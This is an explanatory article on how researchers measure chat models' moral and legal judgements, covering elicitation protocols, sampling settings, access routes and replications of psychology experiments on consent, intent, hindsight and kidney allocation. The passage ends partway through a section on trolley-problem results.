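# Testing the moral and legal judgement of deployed chat models, and comparing closed models with open ones

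## What is measured when a chat model is asked for a verdict

A chat model is a language model trained to answer in conversation. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models (which run ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, psychologists, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have given such models moral dilemmas and legal questions and published the answers as the models' moral or legal judgement.

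A published figure such as "the model approves in 70% of cases" results from a series of steps. The researcher decides some of them, and the provider (the company that runs the model and answers the requests) decides others, often without disclosing its choices. A change at almost any step can change the figure.

### From a dilemma to a number

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put twenty moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The paper includes the prompt templates, so a reader can follow one case, such as the dilemma about assisted suicide, from start to finish.

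The measurement starts with a vignette, a short written case for a person or model to judge. Huang took nineteen of the twenty vignettes word for word from materials that psychologists had already used with people. This lets the study compare the models' judgements with people's, but the texts may well have been in the models' training data.

Huang also varied the instructions, asking about the same story in three ways. One was a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the listed answers, here yes or no to whether it approved of the action. Another asked the model to rate how morally acceptable the action was on a scale from 0 to 10. The third asked it to state in its own words what it would do. The instructions, answer options, order of the options, settings and scoring method together make up what researchers call the elicitation protocol.

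A request to a chat model can include a system prompt before the user's message. This prompt gives standing instructions on role, tone or format, and users of a finished product often never see it. The provider writes it in a consumer app, but a researcher who queries the model from a program can write it or leave it out. Huang left it out, except for one line that told the two Gemini models to use a readable format.

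The answer also depends on the model's settings, of which temperature is the best known. A language model works one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Before the software draws a token, the temperature, *T*, changes each probability *p* to a value proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 these become about 0.84 and 0.16, and at *T* = 2 about 0.60 and 0.40. As *T* approaches 0, the model returns the most likely answer nearly every time, so the data no longer show that "no" had a probability of 0.3 at *T* = 1.

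Huang ran every call at temperature 1, and many of the models allowed no other setting. Many current models produce reasoning, which is working text that comes before the answer, and providers have removed the temperature setting from many of these. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature and log-probability settings whenever reasoning is on. Reasoning can be turned off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also instructs developers to omit temperature, and reasoning is always on in those two models. The researcher can still choose an effort level, which controls how much the model reasons.

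Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. In the example above, they are about −0.36 for "yes" and −1.20 for "no". When the answer is one word, a researcher who can read them can see how strongly the model favours it without asking the question many times and counting the answers. If the model reasons before answering, they show only the chance of "yes" given the reasoning it has just written.

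A reply may contain no verdict because the question was refused, either by the model, in words, or by a separate filter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Claude Fable 5 has such filters. A request they block returns a technically successful response with a refusal code, so a script that checks only for error messages will miss the refusal. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic also offers an optional fallback that resends declined requests to another Claude model. A researcher who switched it on could collect some verdicts from the wrong model.

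A valid response is one that the researcher can score under the protocol. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), which collected acceptability ratings from 1 to 5 in several languages, coded replies without a number as missing and excluded refusals and empty replies. This rule is reasonable, but the average then covers only the cases that received a number. If refusals cluster on certain dilemmas, those dilemmas drop out of the result. Huang had this problem with two veterinary cases, which triggered refusals at some providers, and left them out of the main comparison.

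Extraction, the step that turns text into data, is trivial for "yes" but harder for ratings. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how gains and losses of money would feel, and their program took the last number in each reply as the rating. Grok 4.3 sometimes answered first and explained afterwards, so on 25 of 2,400 trials the program recorded a sum of money, the end of the scale or another stray number. The researchers could correct these errors because they had kept the raw replies. A person or another model has to interpret free-text replies. Huang had a second model label each decision, with "no clear commitment" among the labels. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini sorted free-form advice into verdict categories, and two people checked a sample of 100 replies. A model used this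 way can misread replies, so its accuracy needs testing too.

Last comes the score. For the ratings, Huang rescaled every answer to run from 0 to 1 and computed a stance:

θ = (average acceptability of the action) − (average acceptability of its alternative)

Each average covers twelve versions of the question, which differ in wording, scale and which end of the scale comes first. The stance is the action's average minus the alternative's, so it can range from −1 to 1. For example, if the action averages 0.8 and the alternative 0.3, the stance is 0.5. The forced choice on the same dilemma instead gives the share of repetitions answered "yes". Either number could be labelled "moral judgement" in a table.

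### Verdicts, ratings, distributions and reasons

A verdict is a category, such as permissible, liable or guilty. Courts need verdicts because they have to decide who wins, and researchers can count them easily. But a verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. A rating does, though one model's 7 out of 10 may not mean the same as another's.

A researcher can send a model the identical prompt many times and record the distribution of its verdicts or ratings. The simplest summary is test-retest agreement, which is how often two runs give the same answer. If the model answers "yes" in four of five runs and "no" in the other, six of the ten possible pairs of runs agree, or 60%.

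It is less clear what the spread of answers represents. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, an early study, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) reran eight psychology experiments on four models and treated repeated answers as akin to answers from different people in one population. The analogy lets researchers use the statistics of psychology, but it is loose because people differ in upbringing, while repeated runs of the same model differ through random sampling. The spread also depends partly on temperature, which the team chose for each model after a few trials: 0.85 for Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, 0.95 for Gemini Pro, and 1.2 for GPT-4, whose scale ran to 2 rather than 1. Extra runs don't add independent cases either. Huang made 1.35 million calls but treated the dilemma as the unit of inference, which left at most eighteen independent cases for any comparison.

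Fourth, a study may record the model's reasons. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) objected in *Discerning What Matters* that earlier work concentrated on predicting verdicts, and scored five abilities instead: picking out the morally relevant features, weighting them, attaching moral reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when information is missing. This emphasis on reasons is familiar in law, where two judges can agree on who wins but disagree on why, and the reasons guide later cases. However, a model's stated reasons are also output, and may not describe what produced the verdict.

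All of these are records of performance. Haas and colleagues, in a 2026 road-map in *Nature*, start from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying knowledge, and performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. In people, competence often explains performance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises the road-map, warns against assuming the same of models, because a good answer to a moral question does not show that the system has the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind it. The road-map adds that a model can produce answers from several incompatible moral standpoints, so even a carefully measured verdict may not reflect a settled view.

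### Judging answers without an answer key

Some questions have a known correct answer. For example, a statute may give a claimant three years to sue, and a bar examination comes with a marking scheme. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), moral test sets range from items with supposedly correct labels to dilemmas designed to be hard choices. Informed people still disagree about the dilemmas after agreeing on every fact.

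Hard legal cases have the same feature. In a 1958 example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but whether it excludes bicycles or roller skates depends on its purpose, on precedent and on how a court reads the word "vehicle". A ruling settles the matter for the parties, but a dissenting judge may still think it wrong, and a higher court may reverse it.

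Researchers therefore compare a model's answers with something other than the truth, and many use human judgements. They give the model a vignette that a sample of people has already judged and check whether the answers match. It is unclear whose answers should count, and matching the majority doesn't prove that a model is right. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) raises this objection to studies that score reasoning by a human standard, including the work of Kilov and colleagues. It argues that where people hold plural values, there is no single human standard to use.

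Legal studies can also use doctrine as a standard, meaning the body of statutes, precedents and accepted principles that a competent lawyer would apply. Within one jurisdiction, doctrine is a firmer standard than a survey, but it helps least in hard cases, where it can support opposing verdicts.

Comparing models with each other requires no outside standard. It can show that two models differ, but not which is better. Two models may also agree only because they were trained on similar text.

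The remaining option is to compare a model with itself, by changing something that ought not to matter and checking whether the answer holds. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) builds a test on the idea that a model tracking the morally relevant features of a case should name the same features after an irrelevant edit. A legal version would swap the names of the parties in a contract dispute. The paper acknowledges that this kind of test is better at detecting failure than at confirming success. For example, a model that found every defendant liable would pass the name swap.

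### Routes to a model

How much of the chain a researcher controls depends on the kind of model and how they access it. The developer of a closed model does not publish its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, so outsiders can use the model only through services the developer permits. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run, but most developers still do not release the training data. Meta, for example, described Llama 2's training data as 2 trillion tokens from a mix of publicly available sources, but did not release the data.

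Researchers usually reach a chat model in one of three ways. They can use the chat interface, which is the website or app that the public uses. They can use an API (application programming interface), which lets their program send prompts and settings to a hosted model. If the model's weights are open, they can also run it on their own machine. Researchers can also reach an open-weight model through a commercial host's API, much as they would a closed model.

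| | Chat interface | API to a closed model | Open-weight model on a commercial host | Open-weight model on one's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot (a fixed version of the model) | Name in a menu; exact version undisclosed | Dated for some models, undated for others | Often only a model name; the host may change what lies behind it | Fixed file |
| System prompt | Provider's, usually hidden | Researcher's | Researcher's | Researcher's |
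| Temperature | Provider's choice | Adjustable on some models | Usually adjustable; the host may not confirm the value | Adjustable |
| Log-probabilities | No | Some models, often only with reasoning off | Depends on the host | Yes |
| Internal activations (the numbers inside the network as it works) | No | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Training data | General description at most | General description at most | Usually unpublished | Usually unpublished |

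The entries for closed models change from one release to the next. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version and keep its behaviour consistent, but the only snapshot it lists is the undated "gpt-6-astra". One of the ten models Huang tested had a date in its identifier. In the chat interface, even the model's name can be uncertain, so reporting only that "we asked ChatGPT" does not identify a model. When OpenAI added GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT in July 2026, it was available on eligible paid plans but not to free users, and access in managed workspaces could depend on the administrator.

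Open-weight models run on a hosted service deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Almeida and colleagues reached Llama 2 through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, and could not extract token probabilities from any of their four models. They could have read Llama 2's probabilities directly on their own hardware. Marks and Vollberg sent all their requests, for both closed and open-weight models, through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes them on to other companies' servers. They warn that it may send requests for the same model name to different servers over time, or to versions with different quantisation (coarser rounding of the weights, which saves memory). They requested a temperature of 0.5 but could not confirm that every model ran at it, and they limit their statistical conclusions to the configuration that the gateway served. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration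 Guide*, the gateway silently ignores any temperature the user sends for that model, so researchers could in good faith report a value that never applied.

### The model and the deployed system

The public uses a deployed system: a chat model plus its system prompt, tools, filters, memory and routing (the mechanism that decides which model handles a request). In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) divide the path from question to answer into nine layers: input handling, the account and its routing, the user's or developer's context, the provider's instructions, the sampling and reasoning settings, the servers, the model weights, the tools, and output processing.

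A researcher using the API writes the messages, adjusts whatever settings the provider exposes, gets tools only on request, and receives raw text. In the chat interface, the provider decides most of this, and saved memory or the subscription tier may also affect the reply. The app and the API may not even run the same weights. Wang and colleagues used documentation and release notes to match the names in each app's menu to API identifiers. They call the match approximate because commercial providers do not generally reveal which version produced a given reply.

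"This GPT model, through the API with no system prompt, approved of the action in 70 of 100 runs" is a claim about a model under stated conditions, while "ChatGPT approves of the action" is a claim about a deployed system. Evidence for the first claim supports the second only if the layers between the model and the user don't change the verdict, which researchers have to measure. Inferring the model's verdict from the app's answer is no safer, because a web search or a hidden instruction may have influenced that answer.

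Whether to test the deployed system or the underlying model depends on the purpose of the study. A regulator who wants to know what citizens hear about their legal rights should test the deployed system, while a researcher who wants to know what training did to a model has reason to remove the layers around it. Problems arise when a study tests one and reports the results as if they came from the other. Almeida and colleagues switched off Gemini Pro's filter for harmful content to get more valid responses. This was sensible for studying the model, but it made what they tested less like what an ordinary user would encounter. Comparisons between closed and open-weight models face the same problem, because a hosted service with its filters on and a model run on a laptop without them can give different verdicts for reasons unrelated to the weights.

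## Psychology experiments repeated on chat models

Psychology experiments on moral judgement usually give one group a story and another group the same story with one detail changed. A difference between the groups' average answers shows that the detail matters. Researchers can give both versions to a chat model many times to see whether the detail also changes the model's answers, then compare the results with the human answers from the original experiment.

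In a 2024 journal article, Almeida and colleagues repeated eight psychology experiments on moral and legal concepts with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and the open-weight Llama 2 Chat 70b. These models are now outdated, but the study is still worth describing in full because it shows most of what can go right and wrong with the method.

### Eight experiments on four models

The team requested 100 answers per model for each experiment, except the one on consent, for which it requested 200. It used a system message to tell the model that it was an artificial intelligence that "reacts to vignettes on psychological scales" and that it must answer only with a number within the range of the scale, without explanation. When people in the original experiment had answered questions one after another, the team also gave the model its own earlier answers.

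The team used different temperatures for different models and warned that this might explain some of the differences between them. It raised the temperature for GPT-4 because the answers hardly varied at the default of 1. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 both ran on Amazon's hosted service, so the team tested Llama 2, its only open-weight model, much as it tested the closed ones.

In the best-known experiment, from 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe used a story about a company chairman who approves a new programme because it will raise profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one version of the story and help it in the other, and in both versions the chairman says he doesn't care. Among people, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Every answer from GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 described the harm as intentional,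 and none described the help that way. Llama 2's answers showed the same pattern less strongly.

The experiment on rules resembles Hart's puzzle about vehicles in the park. Law students in Ireland read about conduct that broke a rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither, and the purpose was morally good or bad. The students treated breaking the purpose as breaking the rule mainly when the purpose was good. All four models showed this pattern, and GPT-4's averages correlated with the students' at 0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But when the researchers took into account how bad each student thought the conduct was, good purposes no longer carried extra weight in the students' answers, while they still did in those of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. This suggests that the students and these two models reached similar verdicts in different ways.

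The models and people disagreed about consent. In each story someone agrees to a medical procedure, to sex or to the police entering their home. The person either thinks the decision through, could do so but doesn't, or is incapable of it. People rated the careless decision at least as valid as the careful one (6.38 against 5.98), although many philosophers and lawyers hold that consent is valid only if the decision is autonomous. The three models with usable answers all rated the careless decision less valid than the careful one. The models also differed in their average ratings across the stories, with GPT-4 at 6.18 and Llama 2 at only 2.22. Llama 2's ratings were so low that it in effect denied that a capable adult who had thought carefully could consent.

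Hindsight matters in law because negligence depends on what someone could have foreseen. If two people drive home equally drunk and only one hits a pedestrian, people tend to judge that driver more harshly, partly because the accident makes the risk look larger in retrospect. The usual measure of such an effect is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the answers. The largest effect among people was 0.83, while the effects for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from 1.43 to 5.97.

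When people saw both outcomes side by side, most of these effects became small. In this version, GPT-4 showed no significant difference in its ratings of probability, recklessness or negligence. Claude 2.1 still showed large differences on most questions, and most of Llama 2's differences grew. The first version of the experiment did not reveal this disagreement between the models.

In the causation experiment, a good overall correlation hid a reversed effect. Billy and Suzy both enter a room at 9am, although their boss has told Billy to stay away, and they set off a motion detector that needs two people. People call Billy more of a cause than if he had been allowed in, and so did all four models. If one person is enough to set off the detector, people call him *less* of a cause when he breaks the instruction. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 leaned the same way as people, though the estimates were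 too uncertain to rule out no effect. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro went the opposite way, yet GPT-4 was the only model whose averages correlated significantly with people's, at 0.68. The experiment had sixteen versions, so 100 answers left only about six for each.

### How many answers could be scored

Requests for 100 answers sometimes produced fewer valid ones. In the deception experiment, the models had to say whether a lie was forbidden, permissible or obligatory, for example when a doctor considers telling a dying woman that her dead son is well. GPT-4 picked an option every time, and Gemini Pro did so 67% of the time. Claude 2.1 wrote long replies instead of picking one in 73% of cases, and Llama 2 did so in all of them. The comparison with people therefore covers only GPT-4 and Gemini Pro.

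The table gives the share of requested answers that the team could score. For the rule experiment, it counts ratings, because each run produced four. The paper lists no exclusions for causation.

| Experiment | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional action | 100% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| Deception | 100% | 67% | 27% | 0% |
| Moral foundations questionnaire | 100% | 47% | 25% | 23% |
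| Rule interpretation | 100% | 92% | 63% | 94% |
| Hindsight, one outcome shown | 99% | 28% | 77% | 54% |
| Hindsight, both outcomes shown | 99% | 27% | 86% | 90% |
| Consent | 99.5% | 61% | Left out | 73% |

The consent analysis excludes Claude 2.1 because it gave no valid answer about sexual consent. GPT-4's answers were closest to people's in most of the experiments, and it was the only model with almost no invalid responses in any of them. The other models' averages include only their valid answers, so the ranking is less certain than the correlations suggest.

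### The "correct answer" effect

Repeated runs of a chat model often give nearly the same answer to a question that divides people. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu named this the "correct answer" effect in 2023, though the answer need not be correct. They had found that an older GPT-3 model gave almost the same answer every time to some questions about politics and moral philosophy.

Almeida and colleagues found the effect in newer models from several companies. In the second hindsight experiment, GPT-4 gave the probability of a bad outcome as 50% in all 99 scored runs. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 also gave their political position as "moderate" every time.

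Low variation also makes an experiment's effects look larger. Suppose blame rises by one point between two versions of a story. People's blame ratings for the harmful chairman had a standard deviation of 1.32, so *d* would be 1 ÷ 1.32, or 0.76. The models' standard deviation averaged 0.30, so the same rise would give a *d* of 3.33. Some of the enormous effects in the hindsight experiment will have come from this narrow spread rather than from a bigger shift in the verdict.

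However, the models' answers about rules varied almost as much as the students', and GPT-4's answers about consent varied more than people's. Somewhat less variation is also to be expected when every run comes from the same model. Reduced variation is a good reason not to replace survey participants with repeated runs, but it isn't evidence that the model's usual verdict is wrong.

### Abstract values and concrete cases

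Moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, traces moral judgements to a few basic values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). Liberty was added later. In the theory's questionnaire, people rate these values in the abstract, for example by saying how much unfairness matters when they decide what is right or wrong. A separate set of vignettes describes concrete violations, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. People who endorse a value in the questionnaire tend to condemn violations of it in the vignettes.

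In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) checked whether this holds for the same four models. They ran each model 200 times, giving it the questionnaire and 68 vignettes in one conversation. The questionnaire came first in half the runs and the vignettes came first in the other half. Only three of Gemini Pro's outputs were usable, and Llama 2's wordy replies overran its length limit. That left GPT-4, with more than 180 usable runs, and Claude 2.1, with 158.

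The team first measured consistency within each instrument using Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to related items rise and fall together. GPT-4 scored 0.81 on the questionnaire and 0.72 on the vignettes, while people scored 0.74 and 0.87. Claude 2.1 scored 0.46 and 0.91.

The team then tested for hypocrisy by using the questionnaire scores to predict the vignette ratings. They calculated R², the share of variation in the ratings that the scores explain. For people, it was between 0.17 and 0.38, depending on the value. For the models, it was mostly below 0.08 and never much above 0.10. When a model's score did predict ratings, they were often for the wrong kind of violation. Claude 2.1's purity score, for example, predicted its ratings for every kind of violation.

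The test shows that variation between runs doesn't behave like variation between people, but "hypocrite" is too strong a word for this result. R² depends on differences between runs, and for a single model these need not reflect any difference in values. A model that strongly endorsed fairness and strongly condemned cheating in every run would be coherent and still score close to zero.

Comparing different models avoids part of this problem. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 such vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each model rated how wrong the behaviour was from 0 to 4, with every vignette in a separate request at default settings. For the xAI models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, Kirgis could read log-probabilities and computed an expected rating from the three most likely answers:

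E = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃

Here *s* is a rating and *p* is its probability. If a model gives 3 a probability of 0.6, 4 a probability of 0.3 and 2 a probability of 0.1, the expected rating is 3.2. For the remaining models he averaged ten answers. The two methods should roughly agree, but the formula counts any probability outside the top three as a rating of zero, which could slightly lower the scores of only the OpenAI and xAI models.

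On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than a US sample had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. Models from the same provider tended to resemble each other, and larger, more capable models were generally further from the human average. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, which include both open-weight and closed models, were among the closest to it. Kirgis tested two to six models per provider against a single human sample, and could not tell which stage of training produced the differences. One explanation he suggests for the loyalty gap is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly.

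### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and gave them a way to avoid choosing. The scenarios came from earlier experiments on people. The study, from Penn State and Mozilla.ai, tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025, five closed and four open-weight, all through hosted APIs. It was presented at a conference in June 2026.

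The main set had 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependants. Each model judged all 14 pairs in a single conversation, in the order that people had seen them, and the team repeated this 60 times at temperature 1. Across the pairs, people chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of responses. The models chose that patient much less often, from 0.24% of responses for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

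The models mostly agreed with the majority of people when patients differed only in age or drinking. But when patients differed in how many dependants they had, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer, contrary to most people, and its choices also depended partly on how the team presented the questions.

Larger differences appeared when considerations conflicted. In another experiment, 289 people compared eight patients in every possible pairing, and each model did so 30 times. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but might still pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had also had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Under such rules, a second factor matters only when patients are equal on the first, and philosophers have long objected to them because they rule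 out trade-offs. In a third set of scenarios, the models agreed with people when one patient was better on every count, but often departed from the majority on pairs that divided people.

The team then repeated the first experiment with a third option, flipping a coin. People used it across most of the scenarios, but the models hardly used it. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people did. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither" or a request for more information made little difference overall. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin almost every time, but much of their output was gibberish.

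The study partly interprets this as overconfidence. But Hadi Hosseini, who led the work, suggested to Fetzer (2026), in the Penn State article *Who gets the kidney?*, that people may choose the coin to avoid responsibility for the outcome. If so, people's use of the coin doesn't only reflect doubt about the right answer, and a model's failure to use it is weaker evidence that the model is certain.

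Another objection is that one model sampled 60 times should not be expected to vary like a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they aren't treating the model as a population. An institution that keeps asking one system will get that system's spread of answers, and if the system always picks the same patient, its advice won't reflect the disagreement among people. This defence is fair as long as the conclusion is about using the model and not about how its "mind" differs from ours.

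The team also trained four open-weight models on 3,960 human decisions. Only one of them, Gemma 3 27B, was among the nine. Training raised the share of held-out choices that Qwen 3 14B predicted correctly from 58% to 77%. It also made the models flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips fell on cases where the person had made a choice instead.

### Whether a human scale works on a model

All these studies borrow their questions from research on people, and the scores may not mean the same thing in a model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) defines construct validity as the accumulated evidence for reading a score as a sign of some underlying trait. Psychologists have gathered that evidence from human samples, so it doesn't automatically apply to models.

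Many questionnaires include items worded in opposite directions, which allows a simple check for consistency. Someone who agrees that "rules should always be obeyed" should disagree that "breaking rules is usually fine". According to *GYROval* (2026), Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models and compared the average answers to the two kinds of item. The correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, as expected, but between +0.61 and +0.81 in the models, so models that agreed more with statements also tended to agree more with their opposites. Habits of responding accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's.

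Cronbach's alpha can miss this kind of failure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier personality research in which models had good alphas even though their answers lacked the structure found in people's. The alphas in the hypocrisy study therefore can't establish that the questionnaire measured values. A low alpha is still informative. Almeida and colleagues averaged three questions into one measure of valid consent, and answers to the three were reasonably consistent in people (0.74), less so in GPT-4 (0.63) and hardly at all in Llama 2 (0.23).

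In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, emotion and other subjects to find out what the scores measure. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models. It seems to reflect partly how readily a model endorses statements about feelings and bodily experience, and partly how socially desirable its answers are. If two models score differently on both an empathy scale and a values scale, one general habit of answering may therefore explain both differences.

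The most practical way to check a psychological test is to see whether its scores predict behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and moral foundations, then set them related tasks such as writing reference letters, recommending neighbourhoods and advising on everyday dilemmas. The test scores correlated with each other much as theory predicts. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism. But the scores had weak or negative correlations with behaviour on the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but still filled its reference letters for women with words about warmth.

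The researchers suggest that blunt statements about women or race may trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. They used only one task for each trait, and results from another task might have matched the tests better. Even so, a moral foundations score is poor evidence of what advice a model will give.

*The Ethics Engine* (2025) defends using human scales on models, arguing that people and models give correlated answers because both have learned to navigate the same language and concepts. That may well explain why so many of the averages in these studies line up, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular scale works, and the opposite-worded items show how badly one can fail. Kirgis's results are similarly mixed. Loyalty, authority and sanctity scores rose and fell together across models, as the theory predicts, but care and fairness scores did not.

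Experiments that compare two versions of a story give stronger evidence than questionnaires. A model that tends to agree with everything should do so in both versions, so much of that tendency cancels out when researchers subtract one average from the other. The chairman experiment depends only on whether changing help to harm moves the answer, so an absolute blame rating doesn't have to mean the same thing in GPT-4 as in a person.

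### Vignettes the model may already have read

A model could also repeat the result of a published experiment from its training data, without applying any general pattern of judgement. The chairman story has appeared in very many papers since 2003, usually next to the result, and the moral foundations questionnaire is almost as widely available.

Almeida and colleagues accept that this criticism applies to both. They reply that familiarity with the text can't be necessary for a match, because the models also matched people closely on the deception stories, which were still in an unpublished manuscript, and in most cases on a hindsight experiment from 2023. This reply has some force, but the manuscript had a preprint, and lying to spare a dying patient is an old topic in medical ethics, so the training data could have included the same problem in different words. Familiarity doesn't seem to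 be enough for a match either, since the models matched people poorly on the causation experiment, which had been in print since 2017.

Researchers can do better by writing new material. Jung and colleagues had GPT-5 reword every test item, corrected the new wording by hand, and compared how consistently the models and 150 people answered the two versions. Most models fell within the human range, so they were probably not just reciting answers to particular sentences, though a model could still recognise a reworded question.

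A stronger method is to change the facts so that the remembered answer no longer fits. The causation experiment already does this. The direction the effect should take depends on whether one person or two can trigger the detector, so a model that had learned only that "rule-breakers cause more" would fail. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro gave just that pattern. Researchers can do the same with the kidney scenarios by generating patients whose combinations of age, habits and illnesses appear in no published study.

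### Response patterns without mental states

Almeida and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether chat models have moral beliefs. They use words such as "intuition" because psychology uses them, and say that if models have no mental states, the words should refer to whatever plays a similar role in producing the answers. They justify borrowing psychology's method on practical grounds, arguing that people explain their own judgements unreliably and models do no better, so researchers learn more in both cases by changing the story and seeing how the verdict changes.

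On this reading, the chairman experiment supports a modest claim: under one set of instructions, whether three models called a side effect intentional depended on whether it was morally good or bad. This is useful to anyone who plans to ask such a model about intent in a legal case, whether or not the model has beliefs. However, the claim depends on the instructions, and the pattern would be of little use if it vanished when the answer options were reordered.

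## How wording and answer format change the verdict

Swapping the order of the answer options is one of the easiest ways to check a verdict, because the story and the options stay the same. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues built this check into their MoralChoice survey in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). The 28 models they tested are long outdated, but researchers still use their way of averaging the answers, for example in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026).

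### Averaging over several question forms

MoralChoice contains 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 of them one action is clearly better, such as waiting for a pedestrian to cross rather than driving into them. In the other 680 neither action is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life. For each scenario, the team asked the model in three ways, to answer A or B, to repeat the action it chooses, and to compare the two actions. They asked each version with the actions in both orders, which makes six question forms.

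Each model answered every form five or ten times at temperature 1. The share of valid answers that pick an action is the action likelihood for that form, and the average over all the forms is the marginal action likelihood:

P(a) = (1/n) × [p₁(a) + p₂(a) + … + pₙ(a)]

Here *n* is the number of question forms and *pᵢ(a)* is the likelihood of action *a* under form *i*. The researchers chose to weight every form equally. Nobody knows how often real users phrase a question each way, and other weights could give a different result.

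In a simplified case with one wording and two orders, a model chooses an action 8 times in 10 when it is listed first and 4 times in 10 when it is listed second. The marginal action likelihood is (0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.6, which suggests a mild preference for the action. A researcher who had used only the first order would report that the model favours the action, and one who had used only the second would report that it doesn't. A model that chose the action 6 times in 10 in either order would also score 0.6, so the score alone doesn't show whether order affected the choice.

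Scherrer and colleagues therefore report a consistency score next to the average. It is 1 minus the average distance between the answers to each form and the answers pooled over all forms. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.) These three imaginary models have the same average but very different consistency:

| Chosen when listed first | Chosen when listed second | Marginal action likelihood | Consistency |
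|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 10 | 6 in 10 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 8 in 10 | 4 in 10 | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| 10 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 0.6 | 0.39 |

In the survey, several of the smallest models looked undecided even when one action was clearly better. OpenAI's small models were confident on each form of the question but contradicted themselves between forms, while Google's and BigScience's were unsure whatever the form. Some of the largest closed models, including GPT-4, leaned one way even in the ambiguous scenarios, typically by about 80% to 20%. The team suspected that training on human preferences had produced these leanings, but did not test this.

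The average also depends on how researchers treat refusals. Scherrer and colleagues excluded invalid answers, and if a form produced no valid answer, they entered a likelihood of 0.5. A model that refused every time would therefore look the same as one that split its answers evenly.

### Small edits with large effects

In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it towards one person. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever. The answer was yes in 41.5% of replies from GPT-4o and 99.2% of replies from o1-mini, which reasons before it answers. Pfeffer et al. concluded that reasoning had made the model more utilitarian, meaning more likely to endorse harming one person to save several.

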